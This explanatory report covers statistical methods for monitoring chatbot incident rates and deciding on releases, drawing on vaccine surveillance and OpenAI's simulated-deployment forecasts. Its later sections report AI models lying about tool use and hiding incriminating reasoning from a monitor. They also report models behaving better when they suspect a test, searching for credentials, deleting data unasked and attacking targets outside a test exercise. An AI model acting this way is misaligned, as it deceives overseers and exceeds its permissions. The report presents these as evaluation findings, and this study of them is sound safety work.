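Testing all the data collected so far each week causes fewer false alarms than testing each week's data separately, because successive tests share most of their data. Even so, running a standard two-sided 5% test 50 times at even intervals gives about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing only once, at the end of the year, avoids this but leaves users exposed to a dangerous release for months.

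*Sequential tests* solve the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. They can also need less data, because they can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a sequential test of whether one language model beat another by at least two points used 63% of the examples that a fixed-size test needed.

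### A sequential test, step by step

Vaccine monitoring has the same problem, since a rare side effect may appear only after millions of people have had the vaccine. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink receives new health records every week and analyzes them with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and colleagues described in 2011. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* reports an early use of the method on a meningitis vaccine for adolescents, with weekly data from eight health plans. The method is still used, for example in the monthly analyses in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

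Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 per 100,000 user-weeks for a severe kind of incident, and 100,000 people use its product each week. At the limit, it should expect one incident a week. Let *μ* be the number expected so far and *c* the number observed. Whenever *c* is larger than *μ*, the test statistic is

*c* × log(*c* ÷ *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*),

and otherwise it is zero. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed count is at the best-fitting rate than at the limit.

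Before launch, the company decides how long to monitor and how many incidents it must see before an alarm is possible. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) lists the critical values. If monitoring lasts long enough for 20 expected incidents and an alarm requires at least three observed incidents, the critical value is 3.29. If the true rate is at the limit, the statistic has at most a 5% chance of reaching 3.29 at any time in the 20 weeks.

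| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.93 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 7 | 15 | 3.43 |

The alarm comes in week 7. An ordinary 5% test on the same totals would have raised it in week 5, when the chance of ten or more incidents with five expected was 3.2%, but repeating that test every week would inflate the false-alarm rate.

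Kulldorff and Silva calculate that this design has a 94% chance of detecting a rate twice the limit, and that detection takes 6.6 weeks on average. It almost always detects a rate four times the limit, in about 1.4 weeks, but has only a 49% chance of detecting a rate 50% above the limit. Extending the monitoring to 100 expected incidents raises that chance to 98%, though an alarm then takes more than six months on average.

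The minimum of three incidents prevents reviews triggered by very little data, such as a single incident in the first hour and a half. It also helps the test detect a doubled rate sooner, because ruling out the earliest alarms allows a lower critical value later. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six incidents.

MaxSPRT assumes that past data don't change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the anchoring assumption. The assumption fails for a chatbot log whenever reviewers overturn an earlier decision or a late complaint reveals an old incident. Counting each week only after its reviews are complete largely solves the problem but delays every alarm.

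### False alarms that a sequential test can't prevent

The standard test also assumes that the company knows the expected number exactly. This is true when the limit is a fixed number, but a company that compares a new release with an old one has to estimate the old rate, and users may have changed in the meantime.

In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters using records of swine flu vaccinations in 2009 and 2010. They chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, and compared their rates after vaccination with rates from the previous year. Over nine monthly checks, uncorrected tests raised a false alarm for 28.0% of these outcomes. MaxSPRT reduced this only to 18.3%, compared with the intended 5%.

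The remaining false alarms came mostly from differences between the two years and between the two groups of patients. Schuemie and colleagues used the harmless outcomes to estimate the usual size of these differences, then raised the alarm threshold to account for them. This reduced false alarms to 5.4%. In their simulations, the same correction often made real effects harder to detect.

A chatbot company could do the same with events that a model update should not affect, such as users mentioning a house move. If many of these rates appear to jump after an update, the mix of users or the logging has probably changed. The company could also compare the same users before and after the update. In the vaccine study, comparing each person's weeks after vaccination with that person's other weeks gave a false-alarm rate of 4.3% without any correction. For chatbot users, this comparison would have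 to count repeat incidents and would leave out everyone who joined after the update.

### Monitoring with few human labels

MaxSPRT needs a confirmed count. If reviewers can read only a random sample, a company can use a *betting test*, which keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the form that Cao (2026) uses in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, each checked item multiplies the score by

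1 + *λ* × (*L* − *τ*),

where *L* is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, *τ* is the limit, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With a limit of 50 per 100,000 and *λ* = 1, an incident roughly doubles the score and a clean user-week reduces it by 0.05%. If the true rate is at or below the limit, the score doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm at 20.

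If the true rate is double the limit, the score reaches 20 after about 15,500 checked user-weeks, which contain about 15 or 16 incidents. This is about as many incidents as in the MaxSPRT example, but people have to read thousands of clean user-weeks to find them.

A grader can reduce that work. The method from the previous section that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026 raises an alarm when

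lower bound on the average risk since launch > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance.

The lower bound holds at all times at once, so checking it often doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues set the total chance of a false alarm at 25%, with 20 percentage points for the risk since launch and 5 for the original risk.

One test of the method used a small language model that answered questions. Each step added one human-labelled answer and 15 machine-labelled ones. The test included harder questions from step 200, and the average error had passed the permitted level by step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. When graders were compared, the strongest led to an alarm at about step 450 and the weakest at about step 509.

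The machine labels helped only modestly, and the model's failure rate was far above an acceptable rate of serious incidents for a chatbot. At a rate of 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations, 500 human-labeled conversations would contain 0.25 incidents on average. A company would need to label many more conversations or concentrate its labeling on flagged ones, as in the stratified audit.

Averaging since launch also makes the method slow to detect a late change. Suppose a product's rate is 50 for 40 weeks and then doubles to 100. With a tolerance of 20, the average doesn't exceed 70 until 27 weeks after the change. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they wanted to find lasting deterioration. A company could restart the calculation at each release and run a second monitor on recent weeks.

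The choice of which conversations to review also matters. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) develops a betting test that decides whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a tolerance. A standard way to choose items for labelling rarely picks those that the grader is confident about. In the paper's simulations, this approach needed more human labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. A surprising label counts very heavily when its item had little chance of selection, so the test has to keep all its bets small in case it meets one. The paper's method labels an item more often the further the truth could fall below the grader's prediction. For incidents, the equivalent is to keep checking conversations that the grader confidently calls safe.

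A change in what users talk about can help a company decide when to check more conversations. In Cao's study, a model that predicted incomes in California had an error rate of 17.1%. People in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from Californians by comparable amounts, but the error fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore lets a change in inputs trigger more labelling but never an alarm. If conversations about suicide surge after a celebrity's death, a company could assign more reviewers to them and start a safety review only if confirmed incidents rise. This can require a lot of labelling even when nothing is wrong. In Cao's experiments, the system sometimes requested nearly every label after a harmless change.

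### Absolute limits, relative limits and single events

A company can start a safety review when its incident rate exceeds a fixed number or the last release's rate, or after one sufficiently severe event.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | More than 60 per 100,000 user-weeks | Does not drift over time | Any error in the measured level affects it |
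| Limit relative to the last release | More than 10% above the previous model | Errors common to both releases largely cancel | Small increases can add up |
| Single severe event | One death after the chatbot encouraged suicide | Needs no denominator | Too frequent on a very large product |

An absolute limit is the easiest to explain to outsiders, but it depends on measuring the incident rate correctly. If the grader misses half of all incidents, the true rate can reach 120 before the confirmed rate reaches a limit of 60.

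A relative limit is less sensitive to such errors if they affect both releases equally. The company has to choose a margin, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) advises basing it on how large a difference would matter in practice. But if each release may have a rate 10% higher than the one before, the tenth can have 2.6 times the original rate. The company can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed older release, or by adding an absolute limit.

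Relative limits also need a lot of data. If two releases each have 130 incidents over the same amount of use, the estimated ratio of their rates is 1, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.28. The company would need about 1,700 incidents per release to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% increase when the releases are equally safe. At 50 incidents per 100,000 user-weeks, that means roughly 3.5 million user-weeks per release.

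Better record-keeping can make a newer product look worse. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods by comparing an older whooping cough vaccine with its replacement. Researchers knew the older vaccine caused more seizures, but the data appeared to show that the newer one did, most likely because the system had become better at recording seizures over time. Randomly assigning users to the old and new releases in the same weeks would avoid this problem in a chatbot comparison.

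For the most severe harms, a rate may be impossible to use. A product with 100,000 weekly users has 400,000 user-weeks in four weeks. Even with no incidents, the upper bound is 7.5 per million user-weeks, so the upper-end rule would start a review every time if the limit were one per million. Starting a review after any single incident is more practical. Suppose the limit is one per 100 million user-weeks and a product with a million weekly users has an incident in its first week. At the permitted rate, the chance of that happening was 1%.

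At 900 million weekly users, the same permitted rate would mean nine incidents a week. A company that size could still investigate the cause of each one, but it would need a rate to tell whether the product was getting worse. Kulldorff and Silva say that raising an alarm after a single event is unsuitable for monitoring a vaccine already in general use but may be appropriate in an early clinical trial.

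### Are cheap reviews on weak evidence worthwhile?

The vaccine programme's record supports starting reviews on weak evidence. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of monitoring five vaccines among 9.2 million people. Of the ten alarms the system raised, nine were false and one led to a change in national vaccination policy. At that ratio, early reviews are worthwhile if catching one real problem is worth more than the effort of ten reviews.

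For a widely used chatbot, accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier detection is probably worthwhile if the first review is small. Two people might spend a day rereading the confirmed incidents and checking whether the grader, the mix of users or the logging had changed. Most of the causes of false alarms that Yih and colleagues list are similar, such as imprecise background rates and changes in how doctors coded diagnoses. Kulldorff and Silva add that delay is harmful after launch because the whole population is exposed while the evidence accumulates.

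The objection to the upper-end rule is that after a few false alarms, staff may close the next review without looking. With a limit of 60 and a true rate of 50, the rule would start five or six reviews a year, even though the product is within its limit. Raising the limit to 70 would reduce false reviews to about one every five years, but a product with a rate of 60 would then escape review in about half of the four-week periods. A company can make this choice openly by deciding how many false reviews a year it can handle and setting the limit to match.

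A noisy limit is also easy to game. A team that wants to avoid a review could narrow the definition of an incident, raise the grader's threshold, or leave difficult cases unconfirmed until the period ends. Under the lower-end rule, it could also collect less data, because a wider interval makes an alarm less likely. The upper-end rule gives the team an incentive to collect more data, which is a good reason to use it for the first, low-effort review.

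A team can also get past a limit by trying repeatedly. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a developer with 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When the developer tested every candidate on the same data and released any that passed, at least one harmful update was released in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A team that adjusts a model after each failed check and retests it on the same log runs a similar risk, so each new attempt needs fresh data or a stricter test.

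A two-stage rule answers much of the objection. The short review starts when the upper end of the interval exceeds the limit or a single severe event occurs. Major steps, such as withdrawing a model, require either a cause that the reviewers have confirmed or an interval whose lower end is also above the limit. Someone outside the product team should maintain the definitions and the grader's settings, and record what each review found. Yih and colleagues used what they learned from their false alarms to correct some of the causes, though they expect others to remain in any such system.

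## Using deployment rates to decide on a release

In a safety review of a model that people already use, the log contains that model's own incidents. When a company is deciding whether to release a new model, few people outside the company have tried it, and the log comes from the old model. The new model can behave differently, and the people who use it and what they ask it to do can also change after release.

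Mistakes about a release also do more harm. An unnecessary review may waste a day, but an unnecessary delay keeps people on the old model, which may be the more dangerous one. Suppose a product has a million weekly users, the old model's hazard is 50 first incidents per 100,000 user-weeks, and the company has to decide before it knows whether the new model's hazard is 40 or 80. If it is 40, each week of delay allows about 100 first incidents that the new model would have avoided. If it is 80, each week after release adds about 300.

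### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by having it answer messages that people sent to an older one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical details.

Before releasing a new model, the company tests it on old conversations, including the one in which a chatbot encouraged Dana to harm herself. It keeps everything up to one of Dana's messages, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. It does the same for a large random sample of messages from other conversations. A grader labels the new replies, and the share it labels as bad is the forecast for real traffic. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour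 that nobody has defined yet. After the release, the company runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the rest were kinds of deception, such as inventing web search results.

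Replayed conversations have an advantage over invented tests because models often recognize a test and may behave better in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. "Calculator hacking" means the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something.

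| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But it missed a rise of similar size in emotional reliance, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

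Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a rate would rise or fall. They compared it with the Challenging Prompts tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. These tests reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

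That gap comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so those tests predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Without the three extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older tests in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

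A simple forecast that is harder to beat assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better on the overall score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance (*p* = 0.66).

The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the first group because large changes matter most for a release. But before the release, a company knows only which categories the simulation predicts will change. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five got the direction right, while the other three predicted falls in harassment,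 calculator hacking and made-up facts, all of which rose.

The *p*-value's history is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These gave a *p*-value of 0.20 against the old rate. They later found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this raised the *p*-value to 0.66. They reported both the error and its effect. Outsiders would have no way to discover such an error from most companies' safety documents.

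### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

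That is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the problem came from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves the public, which they have since removed. Tools are harder to simulate, because an agent may search the web or edit files, and the company can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems. A second model can make up plausible tool results instead. In an experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a judge shown a real and a simulated session at first mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code and past tool results.

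The conversations also change over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A forecast should therefore probably use the most recent conversations, and a company comparing a new release with "the old rate" needs to say which weeks that rate covers.

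OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a product that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they could therefore count on finding one only if it occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies.

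### From bad replies to harmed users

The forecasts are rates per reply, but a hazard is a rate per user per week. To protect privacy, OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis, so nobody can tell whether ten bad replies went to ten people or to one.

Suppose every user receives 20 replies a week and 3.7 in every 100,000 replies are unsafe replies about self-harm, the rate measured for GPT-5.4. If no user gets more than one such reply in a week, about 74 in 100,000 users are affected each week. If each affected user gets ten, about 7 in 100,000 are affected. Some of these users will have had an incident in an earlier week, so neither figure is a hazard.

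The simulation also replaces only one reply, and everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. A new model that leads people into trouble gradually, over 30 replies, could therefore look harmless. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but in the simulated mental-health conversations described earlier, a chatbot's own replies affected how badly it behaved later. The sample is also limited to people who were still using the old model, so it has no conversations to replay for people who had already left or who will join because of the new one.

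A company could estimate something closer to a hazard by sampling *user-weeks* instead of messages. It would replay every message in a sampled week, record whether any new reply met the definition of an incident, and identify the user only by a random code. This takes many simulated replies. At 20 replies a week, 200,000 simulated replies would cover just 10,000 user-weeks, and at a rate of 50 incidents per 100,000 user-weeks, the company should expect five incidents.

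For now, the simulation is probably most useful for estimating a ratio between two models. Suppose the old model's hazard is 50, the limit is 60, and the new model gives 20% fewer bad replies in the simulation. If users are otherwise the same, the forecast hazard is 40. Half of the forecasts in OpenAI's study were off by more than a factor of 1.5, so if overestimates and underestimates are equally common, there is about a one-in-four chance that the true hazard is above 60. For that chance to be 5%, the forecast would have to be about 22, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 21-fold miss suggests that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

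### Predicted rates in system cards

OpenAI has started to include such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from the model would potentially violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower because other safeguards block some replies, and it warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

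GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time on the Challenging Prompts for harassment, which are deliberately difficult. That is over 300 times the rate forecast for normal traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A monitor graded misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra had 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 (0.135%). If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's is about 0.31 to 0.70, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

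A more serious possibility is that the monitor is less sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour than to Sol's. It relies largely on the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be a little under half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's to produce these counts. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because OpenAI says that many severe actions are obvious without the reasoning, and Astra also did better on other tests. In one, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But the true improvement could be smaller than 53%.

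In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. One kind of misbehaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common, which the total does not show.

OpenAI cautions that these figures are mainly evidence about use inside the company. It does not appear to have published a predicted rate for GPT-6 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, or a rate above which it would withhold any model.

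### How companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs its releases, sets requirements based on a model's capabilities. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI will not release it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework leaves these people to judge what is sufficient.

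OpenAI described the process in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 summarized in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves from research in an isolated environment to use by staff, and then to public release. Before each move, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

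Rates can inform this process at two points. Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI runs it on past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. Before the public can use it, reviewers look again at the alerts it set off during staff use. But staff are a poor sample of the public because they mostly use the model for work. Their use would rarely show how it responds to a lonely teenager.

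OpenAI also wants to move towards *safety cases*, which its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The post is about permission to continue training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says AI companies can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

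The main claim in a safety case for a release could be about a hazard, for example that the new model will cause fewer than 60 first incidents per 100,000 user-weeks among adults. The company would need separate evidence that the old model's estimated rate is right, that the simulation predicts the ratio between the models well enough, and that the new model will not attract users who are much more vulnerable. Writing these three points down would show reviewers which is weakest. It would usually be the last, because the company has no data on it until the release.

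Anthropic and Google have broadly similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies share features such as conditions for halting development and set times for evaluations before and after deployment. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, all three companies also offer their most capable systems for cybersecurity only to users they have vetted. None of the three appears to have published a maximum incident rate for ordinary users.

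Without a threshold fixed in advance, a company under pressure to release can always decide afterwards that the rate it found was acceptable. Two reasonable arguments against a threshold are that product teams could game a published number and that a company has no rate to measure for a catastrophe that has never happened. Neither argument applies well to common harms such as encouraging self-harm, which companies already count.

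### Releasing in stages

A company can measure the new model's hazard only by letting people use it. It can limit the harm by starting with a small share of users and adding more only if the measured hazard is acceptable.

Suppose a product has 10 million weekly users, and the company gives the new model to a random 0.1% of them for a week, then 1% for two weeks, then 10% for four. The table shows what the company would learn if the true incident rate were 50 per 100,000 user-weeks and nobody left.

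| Stage | User-weeks | Expected first incidents | Typical 95% interval per 100,000 | Upper bound per 100,000 for a kind of incident never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for one week | 10,000 | 5 | 16 to 117 | 30 |
| 1% for two weeks | 200,000 | 100 | 41 to 61 | 1.5 |
| 10% for four weeks | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 48 to 52 | 0.075 |

The first stage would reveal only a very high incident rate. By the end of the second, the company could tell a rate of 50 from one of 100. If the rate were 100, the company would see about 200 incidents in the second stage and could stop the rollout, whereas a full release would cause about 10,000 in the first week. The company would not detect the rarest harms until millions of people had the model.

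This design depends on choosing users at random. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). A limited preview can protect the public while testing continues, but trusted partners, like volunteers who sign up for early access, are unlikely to have the same incident rate as everyone else.

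Random assignment also gives a fair comparison with the old model over the same weeks, unless one model causes more high-risk users to leave than the other does, as in the earlier example of refusals.

Each stage also has to last long enough for incidents to surface. In the earlier example, the company learned of 40% of incidents within a week, so a decision made at the end of the first stage would be based on only two of the five incidents.

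A short trial also can't measure how risk builds up over months. The three stages take seven weeks in all, so they provide no data on a user's 20th week with the new model. If dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, the harm will appear only after the full release. A company could continue the comparison by keeping a small random group on the old model for six months, as long as it ends the trial if one model proves clearly more dangerous.

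Finally, a small trial may not attract the people who do the most damage. Someone who looks for ways around a chatbot's safeguards and posts them online has more reason to try when everyone has the model. So the incident rate could jump after a full release even though the model is the same.

Simulation and staged release work best together. Simulation lets developers hold back a model with obvious faults before any users are exposed to it, and a staged release can then measure any incident rates that the simulation predicted poorly. If OpenAI had first released GPT-5.4 to a random 1% of users, 200,000 labelled replies would have contained about 64 cases of encouraging emotional reliance, compared with about 21 implied by the forecast.

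### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covered how to monitor AI systems after release in a March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4. NIST is not a regulator, so companies don't have to follow the report. Similarly, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements, though the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

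The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that provide systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, have separate duties that take effect later, including having a plan to monitor those systems after they go on sale.

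OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the EU Act and a California law on frontier models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, staff, users or automated monitoring can flag an incident, and a response team then assesses its cause and scope. The framework defines systemic risk by severity, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

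None of these rules appears to set a maximum incident rate. A single event triggers them, which makes sense for a death or a disaster, because investigators shouldn't wait for a confidence interval before looking into one. But a raw count of events can't show which product is more dangerous. At the same rate of one death per 10 million user-weeks, a chatbot with 900 million weekly users would have 90 reports a week, and one with 20,000 would have about one every ten years.

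Requiring companies to report user-weeks along with incidents would be a small change, and it would fix much of this by letting a regulator calculate a rate for each product. The regulator would also need a common definition of an incident and some evidence about each company's grader, because a company that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers without access to a company's logs can run a version of the simulation on public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons; guessing would be right in 50%.

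Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

An error of that size is tolerable for learning which kinds of failure are common, but it is too large to show whether a model meets a limit. WildChat's conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots differently, and Williams and colleagues tested the method only on OpenAI's models. Most importantly, they could calculate the error only because they had the real rates. An outside researcher could publish a forecast but would have to rely on the company to say whether it was right.

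Public incident databases avoid that dependence, but they contain only reported cases and don't measure how much the systems are used. For self-driving cars, the databases agreed with mandatory reports at a rate near chance, with a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company can still learn from these databases about a kind of harm its definitions left out.

Independent testers can study a model before release, but their results depend heavily on the test. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because this change in wording reduced the rate 30-fold, neither figure predicts how often such attacks would happen in real use.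 Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days with Astra and found that it often mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Letting outside assessors into the company is more promising. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure on-site environment, with rules for publishing what they find. Only assessors with this kind of access could check an incident rate by drawing their own random sample of user-weeks, having their own reviewers read it, and comparing the result with the company's figure. If they also received each forecast before the release, the company couldn't revise it after seeing the outcome.
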